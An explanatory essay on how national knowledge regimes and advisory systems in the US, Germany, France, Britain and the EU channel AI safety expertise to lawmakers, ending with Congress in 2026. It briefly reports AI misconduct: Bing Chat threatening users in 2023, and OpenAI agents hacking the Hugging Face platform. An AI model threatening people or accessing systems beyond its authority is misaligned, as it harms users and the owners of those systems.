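# How National Knowledge Regimes Shape Where AI Safety Expertise Reaches Lawmakers

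## What is a knowledge regime, and what does AI safety expertise need from one?

AI safety expertise is knowledge about severe harm from advanced AI, including misuse and loss of human control, and about ways to test for such harm and prevent it. Most people with this knowledge work in universities, AI companies, non-profit institutes and a few government bodies, and hardly any of them write laws. To end up in a statute, their knowledge has to reach lawmakers (legislators and their staff) or the executive (ministers and officials), and how it reaches them differs from country to country.

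A researcher might propose that developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, should have to let outside testers examine a model before release. The people to approach with this proposal differ by city. In Washington, the researcher would probably look for an aide on a congressional committee, perhaps through a think tank. In London, the officials of the responsible department matter more. In Berlin, the researcher needs to reach the ministry division that will write the bill, and it helps to know the coalition parties and the foundations close to them. In Paris, the most likely contact is a minister's adviser or a state body that works for the minister. In Brussels, it is the European Commission while the text is still a draft, and afterwards the rapporteur, the member of the European Parliament who leads its work on the bill.

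### The term and the organisations it covers

John Campbell, a sociologist at Dartmouth College, and Ove Pedersen, a political economist at Copenhagen Business School, developed the idea of a knowledge regime to try to explain such differences. *The National Origins of Policy Ideas* (Campbell and Pedersen, 2014) compares the United States, France, Germany and Denmark, largely through interviews with senior people at policy research organisations. It defines knowledge regimes as "fields of policy research organizations and the institutions that govern them" (quoted in Rozbicka's 2015 review of the book, *Policy ideas through the prism of knowledge regimes and framing*). The governing institutions include tax law, public funding rules and the habits of the civil service. Together, the organisations and institutions produce data, theories and recommendations, and pass them to policymakers.

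Campbell and Pedersen sort the organisations into four kinds:

- Scholarly research organisations resemble universities without students. Academics and professional analysts staff them, often on public money, and they stay politically neutral. The Brookings Institution in Washington is an example.
- Advocacy research organisations usually live on private money and are open about their politics. They put less effort into original research than into packaging findings and promoting them in the media, as the conservative Heritage Foundation does.
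- Party research organisations supply a political party and its members with analysis. The Friedrich Ebert Foundation, close to Germany's Social Democrats, is one.
- State research organisations sit inside government, or a government sets them up to advise on a single question. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, belongs here.

In everyday speech, "think tank" covers both scholarly and advocacy organizations. This can mislead, because a lawmaker may treat a neutral institute quite differently from a campaigning one.

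The theory concerns where ideas come from, and Campbell and Pedersen mostly leave aside why a politician takes up one idea and drops another. Rozbicka reports that they found it enormously difficult to establish which organisations had any influence, since much of the evidence, such as how often policymakers invite them to speak or others cite them, comes from the organisations themselves. An AI safety researcher can therefore study a knowledge regime to learn who supplies advice in a given capital and on what terms, but not whether anybody there will act on it.

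### How the economy and the state shape who produces ideas

*Systemy zarządzania wiedzą i porównawcza ekonomia polityczna*, an earlier paper by Campbell and Pedersen published in Polish in 2008, explains the reasoning behind the theory most clearly. It starts from two distinctions that were already common in political economy.

One distinction concerns the economy. In a liberal market economy, companies respond mainly to prices and decide largely on their own. In a coordinated market economy, companies, unions, banks and sometimes the state bargain to try to reach agreement. The other distinction concerns the state. In a centralised, closed state, a few offices make policy and are well insulated from outside pressure. The winner of an election controls both government and legislature, and a large permanent civil service does the work. In a decentralised, open state, several branches or levels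 of government share power, and the permanent civil service is smaller.

The economy and the structure of the state both affect the market for advice. The economy strongly influences who pays for research and whether rivals need to agree. Where private wealth and voluntary effort do much of what the state does elsewhere, donors found competing research institutes. Where unions and employers negotiate with each other, each side wants analysis that the other will take seriously, and public money tends to support it. The structure of the state affects how many people need outside advice and how easily outsiders can reach them. A minister with a large, confident civil service has in-house analysts, while a legislator in a system of divided power may have an influential vote but only a small staff to advise on it.

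Crossing the two distinctions gives four types, each with a country that stands for it.

| | Liberal market economy | Coordinated market economy |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised, open state | Market-oriented (United States): many privately funded scholarly and advocacy organisations in partisan competition | Consensus-oriented (Germany): a moderate number of organisations, mostly on public money; scholarly, party and state bodies in rough balance |
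| Centralised, closed state | Politically tempered (Britain): a small sector on mixed funding; partisan competition, which strong state research bodies moderate | Statist-technocratic (France): a large publicly funded network; scholarly and state bodies dominate and work in a technocratic, non-partisan way |

The 2014 book replaces Britain with Denmark and uses different labels. Shin's (2016) review lists them as competitive for the United States, statist for France, coordinated for Germany and negotiated for Denmark. Campbell and Pedersen called the 2008 scheme preliminary and thought mixed forms very likely. How well that scheme has held up is open to dispute, but the country descriptions behind it are useful even to readers who doubt its categories.

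### Portraits of the United States, Germany and France

Campbell and Pedersen cite a count from the 1990s of more than a thousand policy research organisations in the United States, over a hundred of them in Washington. They describe growth in waves, starting with institutes such as Brookings, which philanthropists funded and which aimed to make government more rational. After the Second World War the federal government began to buy policy research, and organisations like the RAND Corporation grew up to supply it. The 1970s brought advocacy groups such as Heritage and the Cato Institute, which wanted to move policy in the direction their donors favoured.

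American institutions encouraged this. Tax law makes it easy to found a tax-exempt non-profit. A new president replaces many senior officials, and the newcomers look outside for analysis more readily than career civil servants would. The parties have no research organisations and little control over their members, so a senator who may well vote against the party line needs another source of advice. Congress's many committees give outsiders places to offer it. Even so, Campbell and Pedersen judged that the state's own research bodies had more capacity than the outside ones. The paper gives staff figures of about 900 for the Congressional Research Service and about 200 for the Congressional Budget Office.

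Outsiders without an institutional affiliation do less well in Germany, even though its federal system offers more points of access than most parliamentary democracies do. In Campbell and Pedersen's account, scholarly institutes made up more than half of the country's policy research organisations, and about three quarters of all such organisations received public money, which came with conditions. In the early 1990s the Science Council, which advises government on research, assessed many publicly funded institutes by the standards used for university departments, leaving them little room for campaigning. Advocacy groups had grown to perhaps 30 or 40 per cent of the total without gaining much influence, and ministry officials were traditionally wary of outside advice.

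The German system also encourages consensus. Unions and employers' associations run their own research units, and each main party has a foundation, because all of them have to bring credible analysis to negotiations. Six large economic institutes issued a joint report twice a year and left policy recommendations to others. The institutes often disagreed, but coalition governments provided most of the funding, so they learned to soften their tone. If a researcher's alarming claim about AI survives this process, it could carry weight with every party, but it may be much milder by then.

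In France the state does much of the policy analysis itself. Campbell and Pedersen describe ministries with their own analysts, a national planning commission, and a personal staff of advisers around each minister, called the *cabinet*. Most of these advisers came from the École nationale d'administration, the elite school for civil servants (both the school and the planning commission have since been replaced). Academics from leading universities occasionally joined them, often through personal acquaintance. The national research centre CNRS ran about 1,500 laboratories, but few studied policy. *The field of state expertise*, a 2022 chapter in a survey of French policy analysis, likewise describes the administration as historically a privileged site for producing knowledge about policy.

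Outside organisations had little support. French philanthropy was weak, companies showed little interest in paying for policy research, and people in government distrusted both the market and the parties. Parliament did not regularly seek independent expertise either. Campbell and Pedersen report one exception, in the 1990s, when a president of the right had to share power with a prime minister of the left. Each wanted arguments against the other, and demand for advocacy groups' work rose. The book's later chapter on the country is titled *The Decline of Dirigisme in France*. As dirigisme, the state's direction of the economy, weakened, non-state research bodies gained ground, though often with state support.

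### Where a bill begins

Whom an expert has to convince depends on who is drafting the legislation at each stage. In the United States, only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. The president and the agencies may draft one, but they need a member to sponsor it, and committees can rewrite it or decline to act on it. Congressional aides therefore handle a proposal from its first outline to the final compromise, and they are also the people an expert can hope to meet.

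In Germany and France, members of parliament may introduce bills too, but the executive drafts most of those that become law. A German ministry division writes the first version, other ministries and interested associations comment, and the cabinet adopts a text before it goes to the Bundestag, the elected chamber. A French government bill goes to the Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser, and then to the council of ministers before it reaches parliament. The UK works broadly the same way, and in the EU the Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing laws. By the time a parliamentary committee starts work on a bill, officials have usually settled its structure, and ministers have put effort into agreeing on it.

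An expert who first appears at that stage can still get a definition tightened or a reporting duty added, but getting a new regulator into the bill is much harder. Lawmakers still matter in such systems because they amend bills, question ministers and call for reports, and the parties of a governing coalition may commit to a law before any official starts drafting it. But the expert has to choose between going to the executive early and going to lawmakers later. In Washington, the expert would often go to the same few offices at both stages.

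### Five channels

A channel is a regular route by which outside expertise reaches lawmakers. Five channels recur in the countries discussed here, but their strength varies greatly from country to country.

- Think tanks are policy research organisations outside government that try to inform or influence policy. Kelstrup (2016), in *The Politics of Think Tanks in Europe*, separates an Anglo-American tradition, in which they deal with policymakers on market-like terms, from a Continental one in which the state plays the pivotal role.
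- Secondments and fellowships move a person instead of a paper. In a secondment an expert works temporarily inside a government body while another employer keeps the post open or pays the salary; a fellowship is a funded, time-limited placement in a legislature, an agency or a think tank.
- Party foundations are a German institution: each is close to one party but legally separate from it, and the state provides most of the money. They can carry an idea into a party's programme well before a bill exists.
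- Advisory councils are bodies of experts whom a government or parliament appoints. Some are permanent; others, called ad hoc commissions, answer one question and dissolve.
- Parliamentary committees hold hearings, take written evidence and in many legislatures amend bills. An expert can reach them as a witness, or less visibly through the committee's staff.

The channels only partly correspond to the four kinds of research organisation. A scholarly institute can send both a witness to a committee and a fellow to a member's office. Committees produce few ideas themselves and mostly receive other people's.

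### What makes AI safety ideas hard to carry

Campbell and Pedersen had economic policy in mind, where advisers have better access to evidence than they do in AI safety. State offices such as France's INSEE collect the basic figures, and economists in any institute can rework them and argue about the results. The companies that build frontier AI hold much of the evidence about it. They run many of the tests for dangerous abilities, see what goes wrong during training, and keep the records of attempted misuse. Outside researchers can experiment with a released model, but they can see an unreleased one only if the developer agrees or a law requires it.

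A lawmaker looking for a witness therefore has to choose between company employees, who know the most but must respect their employer's interests and confidentiality rules, and independent researchers, who can speak more freely but know less. The theory gives little help with this choice because it leaves out interest groups. As Rozbicka points out, Campbell and Pedersen exclude them from their four kinds of organisation because they push ideas for paying clients and do little reliable research. For AI, that excludes the lobbying operations of the firms that hold the best data. Those firms can also pay for research at organisations that the theory does include, which is probably easiest where private money matters most. On Rozbicka's reading of the book, private money matters most in the United States and relatively little in France.

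Advice on AI safety can also go out of date quickly. The abilities of frontier models change within months, while a bill often takes a year or more and an ad hoc commission may sit for two. A commission that starts by studying the best current models is therefore likely to report on obsolete ones. A rule that names a particular test or a fixed amount of computing power can be outdated before it takes effect. A rule that lets a regulator choose and revise the tests should last longer, but it requires lawmakers to trust an agency with decisions they cannot foresee. Experts who stay in contact with a legislative office can correct their advice as models change, whereas a printed report stays fixed.

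Experts also disagree about the gravest risks, and lawmakers cannot settle the disagreement by comparing credentials. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work on neural networks that underlies modern AI. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun has publicly dismissed such fears.

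Each type of knowledge regime would seem to handle the dispute differently. In the competitive American regime, both camps find sponsors, and a member of Congress can pick the expert they prefer. A German body that writes joint reports may include only what all its members accept, such as a recommendation that developers record serious incidents, and leave out the unlikely catastrophe that only some of them fear. A French ministry can decide whom to believe, and outsiders may never learn how it decided. None of these is an obviously good way to deal with a danger that may be remote but would be enormous. The American approach at least keeps the minority view in the debate, while the German approach has a better chance of producing a measure that survives a change of government.

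AI safety also has no ministry or profession that is traditionally responsible for it. Medicine has a licensed profession and a health ministry, and nuclear power has engineers and inspectorates. Responsibility for AI is usually spread over ministries for the economy, digital affairs, research, the interior and defence, and no profession can certify who counts as a safety expert. This is a direct problem in a system that relies on ministries for knowledge, since a subject without its own ministry may have no analysts either. In a system of bargaining between organised interests, AI safety researchers lack the kind of old, well-funded association that represents unions and employers. In Congress, the problem is instead that several committees can claim the subject and none can easily settle it.

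Who takes charge of an issue depends partly on how people describe it. Rozbicka compares the book with Falk Daviter's study of two decades of European Union biotechnology policy, which found that the definition of an issue helps to decide who takes part in the debate. She adds, from older research, that expertise enters the policy process only if it fits the prevailing view of the problem. If a government treats AI as a matter of industrial growth, the economics ministry will lead, and a warning about loss of control will sound like a complaint about red tape. If it treats AI as a matter of security, the same warning will reach people who plan for unlikely disasters, though they may prefer to discuss it in secret.

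Campbell and Pedersen (2015), in *Policy Ideas, Knowledge Regimes and Comparative Political Economy*, argue that people often try to rebuild their knowledge regime when they think it has stopped being useful, but that existing institutions shape these attempts, which may fail. The state institutes that several governments have founded since 2023 to test AI models look like attempts of this kind. They employ AI safety researchers within the state and, where companies cooperate, give them access to models before release. Most of the institutes answer to ministers, so lawmakers still need a way to get their findings.

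## How well does the theory hold, and where do Britain and the EU fit?

The theory of knowledge regimes rests largely on interviews. *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews* (Campbell, Quincy and colleagues, 2013) describes how the team behind the 2014 book handled them. The team recorded 101 interviews, averaging 90 minutes, with people at think tanks, government research units and similar organisations. Interviewees described how their organisation did its analysis, how and why it had changed, and what influence they thought it had. The lead researcher and a student assistant devised 60 labels for the themes and tested them on 11 transcripts. They agreed only moderately when working separately, but much more closely after discussing their differences. The team used the labels to find passages again rather than to produce statistics.

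The book adds archival research and follows its four countries over about thirty years, starting in the 1970s. Its interviewees were the people who supplied advice, not the lawmakers who received it, so the method is good for learning how an institute works but poor for learning whether anybody listens to it.

Campbell and Pedersen found that they could hardly measure the influence of a single organisation, so they compared the texts of a small sample of documents instead. They lacked the resources for a larger sample, and Rozbicka questions in a review whether the results hold beyond the one they used. Even a close match between an institute's paper and a government's would prove little about influence, since both might have borrowed from the same professor. To learn how a briefing affects a lawmaker, researchers need something closer to a trial, with a comparison group.

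### Similar habits, different regimes

The book's claims are better supported when it compares countries. Campbell and Pedersen expected that globalisation might have made knowledge regimes more alike. They found that it mostly had not, although research organisations in all four countries had taken up some of the same practices. Where governments adopted similar economic policies, each had usually come to them through its own institutions.

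A companion study, *Knowledge regimes* (Campbell and Pedersen, 2013), shows how this can happen. It compares how experts in the United States and Denmark tried to make sense of the stagflation that hit rich countries in the 1970s, a mixture of high inflation and weak growth that most economists had thought unlikely. In both countries the crisis discredited the usual ways of analysing the economy. It also made the two regimes less alike, as the American one became more competitive and the Danish one more cooperative.

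If AI works like stagflation, governments will turn to different kinds of advisers even after a frightening incident that they all see at the same time. But two countries are weak support for that expectation, and stagflation hit each economy separately, whereas a handful of companies sell the same AI models nearly everywhere.

### Objections to the theory

Some scholars would object to the theory's exclusion of interest groups, since many closely resemble the advocacy research organisations it includes. Some patient associations, for example, run their own research programmes. But if the theory counted every lobbyist as a researcher, it would have trouble distinguishing a knowledge regime from politics in general.

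The line is particularly hard to draw for AI. Frontier AI companies publish research, employ many of the leading safety specialists and lobby against rules they dislike. Their people also write as academics. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines a widely read article in which seventeen researchers asked for strong evidence before strong regulation. Five of them had company ties that the article did not list, including a vice president at Meta and several founders of AI firms. The article later carried a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. A lawmaker who read the article would have seen mostly university affiliations. A study of AI advice therefore has to follow the companies, whether or not it classes them as part of the knowledge regime.

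Another objection is that the book concerns economic policy. *Knowledge Regimes and Comparative Political Economy* (Campbell and Pedersen, 2011) presents the idea as an addition to research on what makes national economies competitive, and it may not apply to the safety of a technology. The best reply is that the institutions in the theory are not specific to economics. The same tax law covers an American institute that studies wages and one that studies AI, and both kinds of expert encounter the same civil service habits in Paris.

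That reply is incomplete. In *A matter of culture*, Bandola-Gill, Andersen and colleagues (2024) mapped several thousand publications on how governments use evidence and found seven clusters of research that differ sharply over what counts as evidence. Health researchers rank studies by quality, with systematic reviews at the top, while environmental researchers often want to include the knowledge of farmers and indigenous peoples. Officials in a health ministry and an economics ministry may therefore disagree about a claim for reasons unrelated to their country. Since AI safety has no settled place in government, the ministry that takes it on may matter nearly as much as the country.

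The book also predates the AI companies that now dominate the field. New organisations do not refute a theory about how institutions shape organisations, and the state institutes for testing AI fit easily into its category of state research bodies. The speed of AI development is a more serious problem for the theory, because Campbell and Pedersen describe regimes that adapt over decades. A regime that slow could still be adjusting to the models of 2023 long after they are obsolete.

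### Biotechnology in Brussels

The strongest challenge to the theory comes from Falk Daviter's *Policy Framing in the European Union* (2011), the study of EU biotechnology policy that Rozbicka reviews alongside the 2014 book. A long conflict over what kind of problem biotechnology posed brought in new participants and reshaped the policy field. The EU ended up with an expanded set of rules that went against the Commission's original objectives.

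Research bodies played a minor part in this. Interest groups dominated both the original definition of the issues and the later redefinitions, which Daviter attributes to their ability to adapt. EU policy passes through many institutions with overlapping powers, so anyone who wants to shape it has to change arguments from one stage to the next. The biotechnology industry was slow and divided when the first proposals appeared, and it lost. It then founded an umbrella body, the European Biotechnology Co-ordination Group, to pool information and coordinate its sectoral associations. Interest groups could also quickly build their own expertise, which left legislators with less need of a research institute.

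Daviter calls the effect of problem definitions on participation a "reverse logic of influence". Rozbicka takes from Claudio Radaelli the related claim that expertise has to fit the prevailing view of a problem. This is plausible, but it becomes circular if a researcher infers that advice fitted from the fact that it succeeded. To test the claim, the researcher has to establish how legislators saw the problem before they received the advice.

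Daviter's evidence covers a single field and a few laws, so it does not refute the idea of a knowledge regime. Rozbicka suggests that the broad mix of groups that supplied the EU with ideas might count as one. Either way, an AI safety research institute that publishes a report and then waits will probably have less influence than an association that takes part at every stage of lawmaking.

### What a public accepts as proof

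While Campbell and Pedersen ask who supplies ideas, Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, asks why people believe them. Her *Designs on Nature* (2005) compares the politics of biotechnology in the United States, Britain and Germany, and introduces the term "civic epistemology" for the established ways a society tests knowledge claims before acting on them.

In her account, Americans start by distrusting experts, whom they expect to have interests of their own. They therefore let opposing sides attack each other's evidence in hearings and courts, and they trust formal methods, such as numerical risk assessment, that seem to leave little room for personal judgement. The British place more trust in individuals who have shown over their careers that they serve the public, and in facts that anyone could in principle observe. Germans trust institutions, and find a committee convincing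 when it represents every relevant viewpoint and its members reason their way to a common position, even behind closed doors.

British policy on embryo research is an example. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on the subject. Its 1984 report proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory. No experiment could prove that 14 was the right number, but Parliament put the limit into law in 1990 and it has held up well. A respected chair and a clear line produced a lasting rule, which a more elaborate risk model might not have done.

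Unlike a map of organisations, Jasanoff's account explains why the same test result needs a different presentation in Washington, London and Berlin, even if the channel is identical. Suppose testers find that a new AI model can help an amateur make a pathogen. In Washington, a rival expert would probably attack the test's design. In London, much might depend on who ran the test and whether members of Parliament could watch a demonstration. In Berlin, people may ask which bodies had a say in the assessment.

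The weakness of such explanations is that culture can account for almost anything after the event. Bandola-Gill and colleagues concede that culture is notoriously hard to define. They take the term "evidence culture" from a 2014 review by Lorenc and others and use it to guide what researchers should look at, without giving it a fixed definition. Jasanoff's categories also come from disputes of the 1980s and 1990s. They are most useful where they give a definite prediction of whom lawmakers will cite.

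### Advice that leaves the civil service

A third body of research, on policy advisory systems, starts with the government receiving advice and maps everyone who gives it. In 1995, the Australian political scientist John Halligan proposed sorting advisers by location and by how much control the government has over what they do. Advisers can sit in the civil service, elsewhere in government (such as on a minister's personal staff) or outside it, and the degree of control can vary within each location. The older assumption was that advisers near the centre of government have the most influence.

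Jonathan Craft and Michael Howlett, writing in 2012 and 2013, argued that this assumption was becoming less useful. Governments were getting more of their advice from consultants, think tanks and others outside the civil service (externalisation), and relying more on advisers who share the minister's politics (politicisation). With so many suppliers, an adviser's location alone is a poor guide to their influence, and the content of the advice matters more. A minister who has to answer a question tomorrow needs different advice from one planning for the next decade.

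AI safety advice is often long-range and technical. If Craft and Howlett are right, its advocates should do better when they can also answer urgent questions, such as what to say about an incident in the morning papers. The approach developed mainly in countries with British-style government, where ministers dominate parliament, so it tends to treat the executive as the only audience for advice, which is a drawback for a study of lawmakers.

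### Placing Britain and the EU

Britain is easier to place than the EU. Campbell and Pedersen's 2008 scheme put it among the centralised states with liberal economies, and Halligan's map shows what has changed within that category. Senior civil servants once had a near-monopoly on advice to ministers. By 2012 the government was openly trying to end it, and had set aside money for ministers to commission policy work from outside Whitehall. More outsiders can now advise ministers, but ministers still largely choose which ones.

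In AI, expertise has partly moved the other way, from outside the state into it. Few British officials had the technical knowledge to examine a frontier model, so the government founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 and hired researchers from universities and companies. Together with Jasanoff's point about trust in people of standing, this suggests that an AI safety expert in Britain gains most from a position close to the executive and a personal reputation that both parties respect. Parliament has to draw on the same small group or find others who can check what the executive's specialists tell it.

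The EU fits none of the four types. It is as open as the United States, with several institutions that can each change a law, but it needs broad agreement among governments and parties, as Germany does. It has no single public whose standards of proof an expert could learn. Parties matter less to its experts than in national capitals, on Rozbicka's reading of Daviter, and there are fewer policy research organisations. The Commission drafts laws for about 450 million people with a staff of around 30,000, and depends heavily on outsiders for technical detail, which companies and associations can supply fastest. The EU is therefore probably best described as an externalised advisory system in which interest groups provide much of the advice that research bodies provide elsewhere.

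Christina Boswell's *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, whose cases include the British Home Office and the European Commission, argues that organisations use research to look competent or to back a position they have already taken, as well as to learn. A body whose powers are contested has an obvious reason to want to look competent. AI safety experts on a Commission panel or a Whitehall advisory board should consider which of these purposes their advice serves.

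### One scientific text for every government

AI offers a fairly direct test of convergence, because governments have asked for a common scientific text. The *International AI Safety Report* originated at the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the project, and a team of more than 30 people writes the report under two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. A panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind and many civil society groups also comment, but the writers decide the final text. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

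The report lists Britain, France, Germany and the EU among those who nominated panel members. It does not list the United States, although researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and MIT helped write it. This is roughly what one would expect of a knowledge regime that operates outside the state.

The report makes no policy recommendations. Its stated purpose is to bring together the scientific evidence, and it says that neither the report nor its panel endorses any approach to regulation. China and Saudi Arabia can therefore nominate experts to the same panel as France, because no government has to accept a conclusion about its own laws. But a lawmaker who reads the chapter on loss of control still needs someone else to turn it into a clause of a bill. National knowledge regimes do that work, so they may remain as different as before even if everyone reads the same report.

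It remains unclear whether any legislature has used the report to write or amend a law. Ministers and world leaders gave it its mandate, and no parliament has a duty to respond to it. A mention in a debate would be weak evidence of such use. It would be more convincing if a committee cited a finding as its reason for recommending a measure. The report's yearly schedule is also a handicap because AI capabilities change quickly. The 2026 edition estimated that AI agents could reliably finish coding tasks that take a programmer about thirty minutes, at least three times as long as the tasks they could finish a year earlier.

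### How much proof does a law need?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for firm data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report does not say how to resolve the dilemma.

Several American politicians have favoured waiting for more evidence. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most capable models, saying that policy must rest on empirical evidence and science. Members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The article by seventeen researchers was more moderate, arguing that the more a policy commits a government, the higher the standard of evidence should be.

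Casper and colleagues object that a high bar for evidence can stop the evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, fixed Bing Chat after it threatened some users in 2023, but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no data in advance. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it. They also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research for decades to delay regulation.

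The proposed solution distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. The paper argues that weak evidence can justify delaying substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules soon, because they produce the missing evidence. It lists fifteen goals for process regulation, including a register of frontier models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and duties to report incidents.

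This argument is persuasive for the less burdensome measures on the list, since a company can register a model or report a serious incident without giving up a product. It is weaker for independent assessments, which take time and expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues are also perhaps too quick to call the costs of registration thresholds negligible, and their history is selective because it includes only warnings that turned out to be right. Still, people who ask for better evidence have no good reason to oppose a rule whose main effect is to provide it.

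The paper's comparison of countries also provides a baseline for judging convergence. In February 2025, the EU fully met nine of the fifteen goals and partly met five. Britain and the United States fully met only one, the existence of a government institute for AI. The first *International AI Safety Report* had appeared a month earlier, too late to have affected these results. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

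Agreement on the science would not necessarily close the gap. Stephen Casper belongs to the writing group of the 2026 report, and so does Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the article that Casper and colleagues criticise. They can approve the same summary of the evidence and still disagree about how much of it a legislature needs.

### Four predictions

The theories make claims that evidence from each country can confirm or refute.

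1. Leaving companies aside, most of the outside experts who give evidence on AI safety to the US Congress will work for organisations that depend on private money. In the Bundestag and the French parliament, most will hold posts that public money pays for. A majority from donor-funded institutes in Berlin or Paris would count against Campbell and Pedersen.
2. In Britain, Germany, France and the EU, the main legal duties on developers of frontier AI will already be in the executive's first draft, and lawmakers will only adjust them. If a parliament or the EU's member governments add a major duty later, experts have more to gain from the later stages than the theory implies.
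3. In Brussels, companies and their associations will outnumber universities and think tanks in the meetings on AI that rapporteurs disclose. If research bodies are equally present, or if legislators take more of their wording from them, Daviter's finding does not carry over from biotechnology.
4. Legislatures will draw on much the same science but trust different messengers. British committees will lean on eminent individuals and the AI Security Institute, German ones on bodies that represent several interests, and American ones on opposing witnesses. If they all rely chiefly on a common text such as the *International AI Safety Report* and recommend similar duties, convergence is stronger than either Jasanoff or Campbell and Pedersen would lead one to expect.

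## Who advises the US Congress on AI safety?

An idea about AI safety often enters Congress as a short memo. A researcher at a think tank or campaign group writes two pages on, say, a duty to report dangerous incidents, and takes them to an aide who handles technology for a member or a committee. If the aide and the member like the idea, House or Senate lawyers draft a bill, and the member looks for co-sponsors, ideally from the other party. The bill then goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold a hearing with expert witnesses and whether the committee will amend the text and vote on it.

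Congress passes only a few per cent of the bills its members introduce, so sponsors often try to attach theirs to a larger bill that has to pass. They usually choose the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence act that Congress has passed every year since the early 1960s.

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced AI chips. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, his office and that of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had earlier written letters together about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. At the time, Banks's office was hosting a fellow from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government. The Senate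 included the bill in its version of the defence act, but negotiators dropped it from the final law. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

An earlier proposal would have required companies to get a licence before developing advanced AI, but it made less progress. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an October 2023 Politico investigation, reports that Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, had shared a detailed licensing plan with about 40 congressional aides from both parties by April of that year. In September he testified to a Senate subcommittee, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had underlined his fears. That same month, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licensing, but Congress never passed it. Alstott's plan may or may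 not have influenced the framework, since other people, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, had also called for licences.

### Committee staff and personal staff

Committee staff work for a committee's chair or for its senior member from the minority party. They specialise in the committee's subjects, plan hearings, find most of the witnesses and write much of the text that members vote on. Personal staff work for a single member and cover many subjects. A member of the House can employ at most 18 permanent staff, some of whom deal with voters' problems in the home district, so the aide for AI may also have to follow energy and banking.

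*Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) describes how committee staff and personal staff work together. Technical knowledge usually starts with the committee staff, who brief the committee's members. Each member's personal staff then interpret the briefing and adjust it to the member's priorities. An expert with a detailed technical proposal therefore has most to gain from committee staff, while one who still needs a sponsor should probably start with a member's own office.

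The majority party in each chamber chairs every committee and hires most committee staff. In the House, the minority usually gets about a third of the staff positions. When control changes, many aides lose their jobs, and experts who have spent years getting to know them have to build new relationships.

Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that they won the House and the Senate in November 2026, with at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of 435 House seats. As the majority, they will choose most of the committees' AI specialists, decide who testifies, and be able to compel companies to hand over documents. *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (MPR News, 2026) lists Elon Musk, whose businesses include an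 AI developer, among the possible targets of their investigations.

New laws will be harder to get. President Trump has promised to veto Democratic bills, and an override takes two thirds of both chambers. If everyone votes, the Democrats would need about 13 Republican senators and 35 Republican representatives. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported plans for many bills on AI systems and data centres. A month later, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported that the party thought action was needed because AI was developing so quickly. But Democrats disagree about what to do. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that in June some wanted a compromise with Republicans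 and others wanted sweeping rules, and that a leading House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft.

An AI safety proposal that appeals only to Democrats may therefore get a hearing in the new Congress, but it has little chance of becoming law before 2029. Some proposals have support in both parties. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of representatives asked House leaders in September 2026 to act on what they called "warning shots". Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes the governance expert Nuala O'Connor, who sees support in both parties for safety requirements, possibly including independent tests and incident reports. The defence act also becomes more attractive under divided government, because a president is reluctant to veto it. Trump vetoed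 it once, in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

### One fellow for one member

Such proposals need members like Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. In June 2026 he introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require frontier AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. About a month later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Irwin notes that no other bill would have required the company to disclose this. Moran also co-sponsored three export-control bills that could end up in the defence act, and the Kill Switch Act, which would require leading developers to keep the ability to shut down or slow their models.

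He has done this without much specialist help. He sits on the tax and ethics committees, and on a select committee on China that has technology staff but cannot send bills to the House floor. So for the next Congress, he is hiring a fellow for his personal office who will work only on AI. Irwin could find no other House member who had directly recruited a dedicated AI fellow, although she expects some to follow. Moran told her that in every other office, the person who handles AI also handles several other subjects.

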